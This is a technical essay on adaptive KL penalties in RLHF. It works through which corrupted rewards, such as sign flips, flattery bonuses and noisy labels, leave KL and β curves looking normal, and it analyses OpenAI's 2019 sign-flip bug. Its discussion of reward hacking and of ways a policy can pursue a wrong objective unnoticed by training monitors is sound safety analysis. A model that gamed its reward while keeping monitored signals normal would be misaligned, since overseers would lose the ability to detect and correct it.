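The correlation of 0.002 follows from a short theorem. An integral controller's action changes at a rate proportional to the error. Over any period in which a quantity ends where it began, its correlation with its own rate of change is zero, because it passes through each value as often going up as going down. By the same reasoning, log β and measured KL should be almost uncorrelated over a stretch in which β ends near where it started. An engineer could take that as evidence that the penalty has no effect, even though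 the penalty keeps KL in place.

### The same model in RLHF

In an adaptive run, measured KL is the controlled variable and log β is the control action. The disturbance is a change in how hard the reward pulls the policy away from the reference model. Stooke and colleagues describe their robots' training similarly, with the penalty coefficient as the control input. As a robot learns to earn more reward, the pressure on its hazard cost can change, and the coefficient has to respond. For KL, the correspondence is derived from the formulas, not from experiments, but it is exact for one kind of disturbance.

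Because the optimal policy depends only on r/β, multiplying every reward by s gives a KL at the optimum that depends only on

log s − log β.

This has the same form as the factory equation, with log s as the disturbance and −log β as the action. In the toy case with two equally likely outputs, KL was 0.33 nats at β = 0.5. If the reward gap doubles and β stays fixed, KL rises to 0.60 nats. A controller with a target of 0.33 nats would raise β to 1, and KL would return to 0.33. Log β would rise by log 2, which equals the size of the disturbance.

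A gradual change is even harder to see in KL. If the pull doubles over 350 updates and KL responds promptly to β, β has to grow by about 0.2% per update. With a target of 6 nats, KL would stay only 0.12 nats above the target during that growth and then return to it. β would end at twice its old value.

### Where the correspondence is loose

The effect of changing β depends on where the policy is, whereas a given adjustment to the packet machine always has the same effect. In the toy case, halving β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.22 nats, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds only 0.04. Stooke and colleagues treat the policy's response as an unknown nonlinear function. The change in log β is only a rough measure of a disturbance's size, unless the disturbance is a pure rescaling of the reward.

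The packet machine also responds immediately, whereas a policy takes many updates to react to a new β. Kennaway notes that an integral controller with a time delay is stable only if its gain is below about one divided by the delay. If a 1% rise in β lowered KL by 1%, the 2019 controller, with its gain of 0.1, would be stable only for delays below about ten updates. A real policy has no single fixed delay, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, but it suggests the controller could make KL oscillate around its target.

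Slowness also changes how a fault first appears. A worn valve adds its full 4 grams to the next packet, whereas a corrupted reward moves the policy step by step, and β can start to rise while KL is still rising. The output chart did well in Tsung's second process because the first reading was so large. An engineer watching KL probably won't get such a large first reading.

The cap on how fast β can change helps the engineer see sudden disturbances. Because β needs at least 35 updates to double, the controller cannot cancel a sudden doubling of the pull any sooner. If the policy reacts faster than that, the KL curve will show a bump, though it may be narrow because 35 updates are less than 2% of a style-task run.

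Hägglund (1992) explains in *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops* that how much of a disturbance reaches the output depends on its speed. The controller cancels slow disturbances, and the process smooths out very fast ones. Disturbances that change about as fast as the loop responds do reach the output, and the feedback may amplify them. By analogy, an adaptive KL curve should still show changes in the reward that come and go over tens of updates. It is much less likely to show a change that sets in slowly and stays.

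β can also change when nothing is wrong. In a healthy run, it should climb to hold back the usual slow rise in KL, and some disturbances are part of the training plan. When Ziegler and colleagues collected new human comparisons during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and each new version could pull on the policy with a different strength. Their rescaling of the scores does not rule this out, because it fixes the variance only for the starting model's outputs, not for the current policy's. Kennaway points out that a thermostat reacts the same way to a candle beside it, a crowd in the room and warm weather outside. β likewise responds to the strength of the pull, whatever the cause.

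Some faults are not disturbances in this sense. If a bug changes which outputs receive high reward but not how strongly the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model, the controller has nothing to correct, and β stays as steady as KL.

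## Which corrupted objectives leave the KL curve unchanged

The formula for the optimal policy can be used to calculate whether a fault changes KL, β, both or neither, given an assumed distribution for the reward model's scores. This section assumes a normal distribution, which is the simplest choice but an idealisation. The numbers below come from algebra, not from training runs. The true reward is the score the engineers intended, and the training reward is the score the code uses.

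### A model with normally distributed rewards

Assume that, for every prompt, the training rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Doing this to a bell curve gives

exp(−r²/2σ²) · exp(r/β) = constant · exp(−(r − σ²/β)²/2σ²).

The result is a bell curve of the same width, centred on σ²/β, so σ²/β is the policy's mean reward. For two bell curves of equal width, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The policy's KL from the reference model is therefore

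KL = σ²/(2β²).

With the 2019 sentiment target of 10 nats and σ = 1, the controller settles at β = 0.224 and the mean reward is 4.47. Eliminating β from the two formulas gives a mean reward of σ√(2·KL), so quadrupling the KL doubles the mean reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if rewards are normal, a policy within K nats of the reference model can improve the mean reward by at most σ√(2K). The optimal policy reaches that limit exactly.

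There is some evidence that real training behaves roughly like this. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that mean reward grew roughly as the square root of KL throughout RLHF training. The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is least certain far out in the tail, where the reference model would produce an output scoring 4.47 or more only about once in 260,000 attempts. A real reward model's scores may not follow the curve that far, and even large samples do not reach that part of the tail. Aouad and colleagues applied the exponential formula to 8,192 real outputs for each of 128 prompts, but a pool of that size cannot represent a policy more than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, from the reference model.

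For any distribution of rewards, KL and β at the optimum depend only on how often the reference model's outputs receive each score, not on which outputs receive it. If two equally likely outputs swap scores, the optimal policy swaps their probabilities and its KL stays the same. A bug that shuffled the scores of a thousand equally likely outputs would therefore change neither the settled KL nor the β that holds it there.

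### A sign error from the start

Suppose a bug multiplies every score by −1 before training begins. A bell curve centred on 0 is symmetric, so the distribution of scores doesn't change, and the controller again settles at β = 0.224 with KL at 10 nats. The mean training reward climbs to 4.47, as it would in a healthy run. But the mean true reward is −4.47, so the policy is producing the kind of output the engineers most wanted to avoid.

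A fixed β would not expose the error. With β fixed at 0.224, KL is also 10 and the true reward is also −4.47. In OpenAI's 2019 sign-flip bug, training likewise minimised the intended reward while the penalty still favoured natural language.

### A reward that is too strong

Now suppose the code multiplies every score by 3, so that σ = 3. The controller raises β to 0.671. Since 3r/0.671 equals r/0.224, the policy is the one the engineers wanted, with a KL of 10 nats and a true reward of 4.47. If the bug appears mid-run, KL may rise briefly because β needs at least 56 updates to triple.

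With β fixed at 0.224, KL would rise from 10 to 90 nats. Over a 24-token continuation, that makes a typical token about 43 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so the text is unlikely to be readable English. Under the normal model, the true reward would be 13.4, but only on the assumption that the reward remains a good guide however far the policy moves. An engineer would have good reason to stop such a run.

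In this case, the controller hides the bug and cancels its effect, but only while β can rise. If the code capped β at 0.5, KL would settle at 18 nats.

The outcome is worse if the extra strength comes from something the engineers did not intend. Suppose the training reward is the true reward plus three times an unrelated score, such as a bonus for flattery. If the two scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. With β fixed at 0.224, KL would rise to 100 nats, but the controller raises β to 0.707 and keeps KL at 10.

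The higher β weakens the intended part of the reward along with the bonus. The true reward falls from 4.47 to 1.41 because flattery accounts for most of the policy's 10 nats of KL. In the model, the fixed-β run has a true reward of 4.47, although that figure means little at 100 nats. The controller has prevented a visible breakdown, but the resulting policy is coherent and mostly pursues the wrong objective, with an ordinary KL curve.

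### A reward that is partly about something else

Corruption can also change what a reward measures without changing its variance. Let the training reward be 0.6 times the true reward plus 0.8 times an independent score. The variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the scores have the same distribution as before. KL is still 10 nats at β = 0.224, whether the controller or the engineer sets β. The mean training reward is 4.47, but the mean true reward is only 0.6 × 4.47 = 2.68.

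The general rule in this model is that, at a given KL,

true reward = c · √(2·KL),

where c is the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over the reference model's outputs, and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. A perfect reward model has c = 1, a sign error gives c = −1, and a reward unrelated to the task gives c = 0. KL is 10 nats in all three cases.

A reward model whose correlation with the true reward is 0.6 is not unusually bad. If both rewards are normally distributed, they disagree about which of two outputs is better in about 30% of pairs. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. It agreed with the labels on 68% of test pairs. When they randomly flipped 40% of the training labels, agreement fell to 60%. If the test labels were perfect,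 60% agreement would correspond to a correlation of 0.31 and a true reward of 1.38. The test labels contain errors, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

Too little training data has a similar effect. Aouad and colleagues prove a second limit for normal rewards: with M comparisons, no policy can gain more true reward than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however large its KL. Here p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, a simple way to represent how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. With 5,000 comparisons and an invented p of 1%, the limit is 3.04σ, the most a policy could gain at a KL of 4.6 nats. A controller with a target of 10 nats would still take the policy to 10.

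They tested how true reward grows with M, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. The best true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though log M without the square root fit about as well for the smallest reward model. They reweighted existing outputs and did not train policies, so the result is stronger evidence for the data limit than for any prediction about a KL controller.

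The normal model also overestimates the true reward gained by optimizing a flawed reward. Its correlation stays at 0.6 however extreme the scores become, so more KL always brings more true reward. The fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues observed suggests that, in practice, the correlation weakens as the policy's scores become more extreme. The true reward at 10 nats could then be well below 2.68. Neither KL nor β would show this, because neither depends on the true reward.

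Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at the same problem one output at a time. Training favours outputs that score above the average for their prompt, so if the reward model puts an output on the wrong side of that average, training moves its probability in the wrong direction. In the 0.6 example, this happens to about 30% of the reference model's outputs. Ono and colleagues give less weight to any output that a small change in the reward model would move across the average, and they report better win rates than competing methods in most of their tests. A KL penalty cannot make this correction because it is calculated only from the two models' probabilities, which don't show whether a score is right.

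### A sign error in mid-run

If the reward's sign flips halfway through a settled run, the mean training reward drops at once from 4.47 to −4.47, because the same outputs now receive the opposite scores. KL stays at 10 nats until the policy changes. Training then moves the policy from one end of the bell curve to the other. If the policy retraces its path, it passes through the reference model, so KL falls to 0 and climbs back. In a fixed-β run, KL settles at 10 again, and the later part of the curve looks like the earlier part.

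The adaptive controller makes this episode easier to spot. β falls by 2% per update while KL is below 8 nats. If the policy crosses from one end to the other at a steady rate over 50 updates, β drops from 0.224 to about 0.09, where the optimal KL is over 60 nats. KL is therefore likely to overshoot its target until β recovers, which takes about another 50 updates. But in a run of two thousand updates, an engineer who checks only the final KL or smooths the curve heavily could still miss the episode.

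Milder errors produce smaller dips in KL. Suppose the new training reward has correlation c with the old one, β is fixed, and the policy's log-probabilities move in a straight line from one optimum to the other. The lowest KL along the way is 10 · (1 + c)/2 nats. KL falls to 8 nats after a switch to the reward with a correlation of 0.6, and to 5 nats after a switch to an uncorrelated reward.

Real training need not follow a straight line. After a sign flip, a policy could shift probability directly from its old outputs to its new ones without returning to ordinary text. Halfway through, it would be an equal mixture of two policies with almost no outputs in common, and its KL would be only log 2 below that of either policy. An engineer could easily mistake the resulting dip from 10 to 9.3 nats for noise.

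### What normalising the reward removes

The fault with the strong flattery bonus at least leaves a trace in β. Normalising the reward to mean 0 and variance 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, can remove that trace too. In the released code, as Hugging Face explains, the score is

gain · raw score + bias.

The code scores a sample of the reference model's outputs and measures the mean m and standard deviation s of the raw scores. It then sets the gain to 1/s and the bias to −m/s. It does this before and after training the reward model.

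Normalisation protects the policy from some errors. If a faulty reward model produces raw scores that are three times too large, s is also three times too large, and the gain shrinks to compensate. Only a bug that acts after normalisation can therefore triple the reward that reaches the policy.

For the reward with the flattery bonus, however, normalisation divides the total by 3.16. β now settles at 0.224, as in a healthy run, instead of 0.707, and the true reward is still 1.41. Fixing β no longer reveals the corruption either, because at β = 0.224 KL is now 10 nats, whereas without normalisation it would have risen to 100. Normalisation cancels the excess reward strength before the controller has to respond to it, and the only remaining trace is the normalisation gain, which is less than a third of its usual value.

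The same code also "whitens" the rewards in each minibatch by dividing them by their standard deviation. It adds the KL penalty before whitening, so whitening scales the score and the penalty by the same factor and leaves r/β unchanged. If the score is three times too strong relative to the penalty after normalisation, it remains so after whitening.

### Lopsided rewards

Normalisation sets the mean and variance of the scores but not the shape of their distribution. A sign error flips a skewed distribution, which can greatly change the KL.

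Suppose the reward is 1 for outputs that pass some test and 0 for the rest, and 1% of the reference model's outputs pass. By the formulas in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal policy's KL cannot exceed −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats, its value when every output passes. A target of 10 nats would therefore be out of reach even without a bug. With a target of 3 nats, the controller settles at β = 0.17, and 77% of the policy's outputs pass.

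If the sign is wrong, the best policy avoids the 1% of outputs that pass. This requires little change, since 99% of the reference model's outputs already fail, and the resulting KL is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats. With β fixed at 0.17, an engineer would see a KL of 0.01 where a healthy run has 3. In an adaptive run, KL would stay as low and β would keep shrinking, as it does with any target that is out of reach, unless β had a floor like the one in *Pixelis*.

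A real run may not stay at 0.01 nats indefinitely. According to the same binary-reward paper, without the penalty, every policy that earns the maximum reward is equally good, however far it is from the reference model. With the sign flipped, that includes every policy that never passes the test. Once β is close to zero, almost nothing holds the policy near the reference model, and random variation in the updates could carry KL up towards its target. The early part of the curve would still look wrong, even if the end looked normal.

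Less extreme shapes give a result in between. One example is an exponential distribution of scores, normalised to mean 0 and variance 1, with many scores slightly below average and a long tail of high ones. To hold KL at 10 nats, the controller needs β = 1.08 with the correct sign and β = 0.000017 with the wrong one. With the wrong sign, β would take about 450 updates to fall from 0.15 to 0.000017, and KL could then reach 10 and look normal for the rest of the run. If β were fixed at 1.08, KL would stay at 0.17 nats with the wrong sign, so for this reward a fixed β makes the error easier to see than the controller does.

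The scores in the 2019 style tasks were not perfectly symmetric either. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place, and flipping all the scores would turn that into +1. At a target of 10 nats, this asymmetry would hardly affect β, provided the other scores were roughly normal, because the policy would favour outputs scoring around 4.47 over those scoring only 1.

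### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested these predictions by deliberately corrupting a reward and comparing an adaptive penalty with a fixed one. Two experiments each come close to covering half of that comparison.

Zhang and colleagues corrupted the reward but did not vary the type of penalty. They trained one reward model on clean comparisons and another on comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, then trained a policy against each with PPO. Scores from a separate reward model rose steadily for the policy trained on clean labels but fell late in training for the one trained on noisy labels. In a direct evaluation, the two policies had win rates of 74.3% and 48.7%, respectively. The policy trained on noisy labels also moved further from the reference model in KL.

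Zhang and colleagues list a constant penalty of 0.05 in their PPO settings. The higher KL was therefore a warning sign of bad labels in a fixed-β run, which the example with a correlation of 0.6 would not predict. In the normal model, a higher KL at the same β means that the noisy reward model's scores were more spread out, so the fault changed the reward's strength as well as its direction. The policies may also have been at different distances from their optima. If the stronger reward caused the higher KL, an adaptive controller would have raised β and brought the two KL curves together, but the paper does not include such a run.

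*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO using an adaptive KL controller, starting from β = 0.05, with PPO using no KL control, and left the reward intact in both. PPO without control reached a high reward at a much higher KL, while the reward in the adaptive run began to drop partway through. The paper attributes the drop to the KL penalty, which grew large enough to outweigh the reward because the policy had moved so far from its starting point. A falling reward in an adaptive run is therefore weak evidence of a corrupted objective, since it can also happen when the reward is sound.

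### The faults side by side

The table gives the settled values in the idealised model. The target is 10 nats and the fixed β is 0.224, except in the last two rows, where they are 3 nats and 0.17.

| Training reward | KL, adaptive | β, adaptive | True reward, adaptive | KL, fixed β | True reward, fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 10 | 0.224 | 4.47 | 10 | 4.47 |
| Sign flipped from the start | 10 | 0.224 | −4.47 | 10 | −4.47 |
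| Sign flipped mid-run | 10, after a dip and probably an overshoot | 0.224, after a dip | −4.47 | 10, after a dip | −4.47 |
| 0.6 × intended + 0.8 × unrelated | 10 | 0.224 | 2.68 | 10 | 2.68 |
| Tripled | 10 | 0.671 | 4.47 | 90 | 13.4 |
| Intended + 3 × unrelated | 10 | 0.707 | 1.41 | 100 | 4.47 |
| Intended + 3 × unrelated, normalised | 10 | 0.224 | 1.41 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 1 for 1% of outputs, as intended | 3 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 3 | 0.77 |
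| 1 for 1% of outputs, sign flipped | 0.01 | keeps falling | about 0 | 0.01 | about 0 |

The adaptive and fixed runs settle at different KL values only when the reward has become stronger and has not been normalised. The adaptive controller keeps this change out of the KL curve, but it still shows up in β. Switching to a fixed β would therefore make an overly strong reward visible in the KL curve. A reward of normal strength that favours the wrong behaviour could still go unnoticed with either kind of penalty.

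## The 2019 sign-flip bug at OpenAI

OpenAI accidentally trained a model on a reward with the wrong sign in 2019, during the project that introduced the adaptive controller. Ziegler and colleagues report that a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, had reversed the sign. The model was supposed to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. Instead it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the starting passage. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

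That paragraph and a nearly identical one in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), appear to be the only first-hand accounts. Neither includes the faulty code, the run's settings or its training curves, so any fuller explanation has to rely on the paper's formulas and its description of the labeling.

### Why the model wrote explicit text

The model was trained towards negative sentiment, and it wrote explicit text rather than text about misery because of the labeling instructions. Labelers had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not choose it even if it expressed a positive attitude, so a cheerful explicit continuation ranked below a gloomy clean one.

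The reward model learned this ranking from labelers' choices among four continuations. Labelers sometimes chose a gloomy continuation because the alternatives were worse. They presumably almost never chose explicit text when a clean alternative was available, so training would have kept lowering its score. Reversing the sign turned the lowest score into the highest.

Ziegler and colleagues write that they told people to give such text "very low ratings", which doesn't quite match a task where people only pick a favourite. In an earlier version of the project, people gave ratings from 1 to 10. The bug may date from that version, or the wording may just be loose.

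The KL penalty probably played a part too. Among outputs with equally bad scores, the optimal policy favours those the reference model is most likely to write. Gibberish would presumably have scored badly as well, but its penalty is large because the reference model almost never produces it. A model fine-tuned on books presumably writes an explicit passage now and then, so the penalty for those is smaller.

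### Which signs the bug reversed

Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that "the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty", and that this kept the text natural. This explanation is confusing because, read literally, it is backwards. If only the reward model's score changes sign, the penalty still works and the text should stay fluent, whereas a penalty with its sign flipped rewards moving away from the reference model.

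There are four possible combinations:

| Reward | KL term | Objective | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| as intended | penalty | r − β log(π/ρ) | fluent text that labelers like |
| reversed | penalty | −r − β log(π/ρ) | fluent text that labelers rate lowest |
| as intended | bonus | r + β log(π/ρ) | gibberish |
| reversed | bonus | −r + β log(π/ρ) | gibberish |

Only a reversed reward with a working penalty fits the outcome.

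A KL bonus leads to gibberish whichever sign the reward has. The best policy then puts all its probability on a single output per prompt and earns β points for every nat of that output's negative log-probability under ρ. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the least likely token has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257. A string of 24 such tokens therefore has a negative log-probability of at least 260 nats. Suppose a readable continuation averages 3 nats per token, or 72 in total. At β = 0.15, the gibberish gets a bonus 28 points larger, which readable text is unlikely to make up in reward because the scores of ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

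The paper's wording makes sense if "the reward" means all of R, including the KL penalty. Reversing R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which would produce gibberish. If the bug also reversed the KL term inside R, that term changed sign twice and became a penalty again.

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a video script by Jai and a co-author who goes by Writer, gives the same reading. Jai and Writer suggest that someone may have deleted a minus sign, which inverted a variable that the code used both in the KL part and in the combined reward. With s for the sign of that variable, the objective would be

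s · (r − s · β log(π/ρ)) = s · r − s² · β log(π/ρ).

Because s² is 1 whether s is 1 or −1, flipping the sign of s reverses the reward but leaves the penalty unchanged. Jai and Writer call their account plausible and note that OpenAI has never revealed the details.

A working KL penalty is the better explanation for the fluent explicit text, though this is an inference. Without one, the policy could also have produced such text for a while before reaching gibberish, but this run had finished by the time anyone looked. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy against their sentiment classifier with no penalty, it ended up repeating a few words.

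It's easy to get this sign wrong. Hugging Face's walkthrough of OpenAI's released code defines the KL term as β times the log-ratio and adds it to the score instead of subtracting it. In the walkthrough's three-token example, the log-ratios add up to 0.26 and the score is 0.4. At β = 0.15, the total reward should be 0.36, but the printed formula gives 0.44, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The mistake is presumably only in the text, because Hugging Face's runs closely matched OpenAI's learning curves.

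### What the KL curve could have shown

If the reward model's scores are symmetric, a reversed reward settles at the same KL and β as the intended one. Even a policy that writes only explicit text can be fairly close to the reference model in KL. If a share p of the reference model's outputs are explicit, a policy that writes only those, in their original proportions, has a KL of −log p, which is 4.6 nats if p is 1 in 100 and 6.9 nats if p is 1 in 1,000. The paper's sentiment target of 10 nats would allow for a share as small as 1 in 22,000.

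The scores were probably not symmetric, because explicit text would have formed a separate group at the bottom of the scale. In an invented example, explicit text makes up 1% of the reference model's outputs and scores five standard deviations below the rest on average, with the same bell-shaped spread. A fixed-β run that settles at a KL of 10 nats with the correct sign would then settle at 14.6 with the wrong one, which an engineer might notice if they had a healthy run for comparison. An adaptive controller would bring KL back to 10 by raising β about 36% above its healthy value, so the difference would show only in the β curve. A different spread of scores within the explicit group would change these figures.

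Ziegler and colleagues do not say whether the faulty run used the controller or which reward the code logged. If it logged the reversed score, the reward curve would have climbed as it does in a successful run. A curve of the reward model's own output would have fallen steeply, and a glance at it would have exposed the bug.

The incident is good evidence that a sign error can train a model toward the wrong goal while its text stays fluent. It doesn't show that a steady KL curve misled anyone, because nobody was awake to look at any curve.

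### When the KL penalty becomes a bonus

A bug that left KL as a bonus would have been much easier to notice. The controller would also have made it worse, because the update rule relies on a larger β lowering KL, and with the sign reversed a larger β raises it.

Such a run starts with KL at zero, so the bonus has no effect yet. The reward moves the policy with no penalty to hold it back, while the controller lowers β as usual. Suppose KL reaches a target of 6 nats after about 50 updates, when β has fallen from 0.15 to 0.055. From then on, the controller raises β because KL is too high, the larger bonus pushes KL higher still, and the controller raises β again. Once KL passes 7.2 nats, β grows at the maximum rate:

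| Updates since KL passed 7.2 nats | β |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 |
| 35 | 0.11 |
| 117 | 0.56 |
| 350 | 56 |

At β = 56, one more nat of KL is worth as much as 56 standard deviations of reward, so the reward model has practically no influence on training. At that point, a style-task run would still have well over a thousand updates left. The clip on the error limits how fast β grows but can't reverse the growth. A ceiling on β would stop the growth, but the policy would still receive a bonus for moving away from the reference model.

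An engineer could spot this failure from the KL curve, the β curve or a single sample of text. KL would also climb with β fixed, but the controller wouldn't add to the rise. OpenAI's bug was harder to spot because the KL term still kept the policy close to the original model. Ziegler and colleagues call the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output" instead of gibberish.

### The Andon cord

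Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the incident by letting any labeler stop the training run. Toyota UK's *Andon* explains that every worker may stop the production line if they spot a threat to a vehicle's quality. But a 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), says that pulling a rope lights a numbered lamp to call a supervisor while the line keeps moving to the next "fixed position". In a reply to a reader, Toyota UK adds that the line stops if nobody can resolve the problem in the time available.

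That last rule, stopping unless someone intervenes, would have mattered most at OpenAI because it protects a training run overnight, when supervisors are asleep and won't see a warning lamp. The run could stop at the end of an update, the equivalent of a fixed position, where the code can save the model and resume later if the alarm was false.

Labelers could help only if they were reading the policy's outputs while it trained, so the suggestion implies that the faulty run collected labels online, from the current policy. With online collection, OpenAI typically received a label about 30 minutes after generating a sample. Under the paper's schedule, labels arrive fastest at the start, with 19% of the labels collected during training arriving in the first tenth of the run and 75% in the first half. Since the policy turned explicit quickly, labelers would probably have seen the problem with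 most of the run still ahead.

Labelers had no way to report the problem, because the task only let them pick the best of four continuations. If all four were explicit, they still had to choose one, and in the data that choice looked like any other. Choosing clean text whenever possible made the problem worse. It trained the next version of the reward model to score explicit text even lower, and the bug turned those lower scores into stronger encouragement to produce it. Jai and Writer describe this as a feedback loop in which harsher judgements produced more explicit text.

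The labelers' answers contained a usable signal. Throughout an online run, some of their comparisons set two outputs from the reference model against two from the policy to measure progress. If the labelers followed the instructions, the policy's win rate must have fallen close to zero. By comparison, labelers preferred a healthy sentiment model to the reference model 88% of the time in the final evaluation. An automatic stop based on the policy's win rate could have ended the faulty run without human intervention. OpenAI reports that drops in label quality were also often discovered only after training.

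A cord that lets labelers stop training protects only against outputs they recognise as wrong. The project's summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and for news articles they did so 98% of the time. OpenAI's researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better, but the labelers preferred the model's news summaries 84% of the time, so they would have had no reason to stop that run.

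To notice a reversed sign, labelers also have to be working during the run. On the sentiment task, labels collected before training worked as well as online ones. For future work, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains, partly because a bug in any component of the online system broke the whole process. With batches, labelers would not see the policy's outputs until that round of training ended, so a reversed sign could again go unnoticed until then.

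## How behaviour can change while KL stays constant

A KL of 10 nats measures how far the policy is from the reference model but not in which direction, just as a ship known to be 10 miles from port could be in many places. An adaptive controller keeps that distance roughly constant, but the policy can still end up far from where it was while staying the same distance from the reference model.

### Policies at the same distance

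Policies that are equally far from the reference model can be even further from each other. In the model with normally distributed rewards, a policy 10 nats from the reference model has a mean score 4.47 standard deviations above the reference model's. Suppose one policy has gained this much in cheerfulness and another in brevity, and the two scores are independent. On a graph with cheerfulness on the horizontal axis, brevity on the vertical axis and the reference model at the origin, the policies are at (4.47, 0) and (0, 4.47). The squared distance between them is 40, and KL is half of that, so they are 20 nats apart. A gloomy policy at (−4.47, 0) is also 10 nats from the reference model but 40 nats from the cheerful one.

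More generally, if the rewards behind two such policies have correlation c, the KL between the policies is 20(1 − c) nats:

| Correlation between the two rewards | KL between the two policies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 8 |
| 0 | 20 |
| −1 | 40 |

At 20 nats, a typical output of one policy is about 485 million times as probable under that policy as under the other.

A policy can also lose a behaviour while KL barely changes. If the reference model declines 5% of requests, a policy that never declines but is otherwise the same has a KL of −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. That is too small to notice on a curve that hovers around 10.

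*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can lose even the best response in this way. In its example, the reference model gives the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training then makes that response extremely rare while the mean reward keeps rising, which the paper calls coverage collapse. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because if it is weak enough to allow much improvement, it pushes back strongly only once the response has almost disappeared. By the arithmetic above, giving up a response with a probability of one in six can take as little as 0.18 nats. The example has a single prompt and was built to prove that coverage collapse can happen, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

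### When the reward model changes during a run

Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times in a run with online labels. If each new version had a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, and each change was independent of the earlier ones, the last version's correlation with the original would be 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38. The final policy would then be 12.5 nats from the policy that the original reward model produced, further than either policy is from the reference model.

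This would barely show in the KL curve. If the policy moved in a straight line after each retraining, KL would dip from 10 to 9.75 nats and recover, 19 times. β would settle at the same value each time, as long as the reward stayed equally strong. The KL and β curves would look the same whether retraining had improved the reward model or a misunderstanding among new labelers had made it a little worse each time.

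A single abrupt failure causes a larger dip in KL if the policy takes the straight path, down to 5 nats for an unrelated reward. But a policy that followed the circle on the graph would stay at 10 nats throughout. The controller pushes the policy towards the circle because it lowers β whenever KL dips, which lets the policy move outwards again. Since β can change by at most 2% per update, this effect matters only when the reward changes slowly.

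### KL between successive policies

KL from the reference model doesn't measure policy changes that leave it constant, so an obvious addition is the KL between each version of the policy and the one before it. Çağatan and Akgün logged both when comparing the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output and doesn't use a reference model.

With the entropy bonus, KL from the reference model rose roughly linearly for the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, without an immediate collapse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar KL values but was severely over-optimised, and no setting of the bonus raised its quality above the starting point. The KL between successive policies was more informative. It kept growing in the entropy-bonus runs, including some that looked healthy early on, despite their lower learning rates. Tightening PPO's clipping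 range to 0.0001 did not stop the growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

In the runs with a KL penalty, the steps between successive policies stayed bounded, even when the penalty was weaker and the policy later over-optimised. Steady steps are therefore not evidence that the policy is improving, though growing steps are a reason to worry. Çağatan and Akgün ran only one seed per setting, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

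In the normal model, a policy can change a lot through updates that each have a very small KL. Suppose it goes halfway around the circle, from cheerful to gloomy, in 500 equal updates. Each update has a KL of only 0.0004 nats from the one before. These add up to 0.2 nats, but the policy ends 40 nats from where it began. If the same 500 steps had pointed in random directions, it would have ended about 0.2 nats away. KL grows with the square of distance, so steps in a consistent direction produce a much larger KL from the starting point than the sum of their individual KLs.

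Many recent recipes limit this kind of step. For example, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, which Lambert describes, ignores tokens on which the model in training and the copy that generates its training text differ too much. This makes individual updates safer but doesn't limit where the model ends up after many of them.

### Quality at a given KL

The quality of a policy at a given KL depends on the reward model used to train it. In the over-optimisation formula that Gao and colleagues published in 2022, d(a − b log d) with d = √KL, the constants a and b vary with the reward model. Take two invented reward models, one with a/b = 3 and the other with a/b = 2. At a KL of 55 nats, a policy trained on the first is at its peak gold score. A policy trained on the second is back at the gold score it started with, and further training makes it worse than the reference model.

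"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, for a given reward model, KL was a fairly consistent guide to where the gold score peaked, with larger policies peaking at about the same KL as smaller ones. At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not improve the gold score, so a penalised run looked better than an unpenalised one without being better.

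*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Policies with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, so a strict KL limit does not stop a policy from learning to write longer answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation. The effect of the amount of training data remained unclear. Aouad and colleagues point out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not produce a clean law for it.

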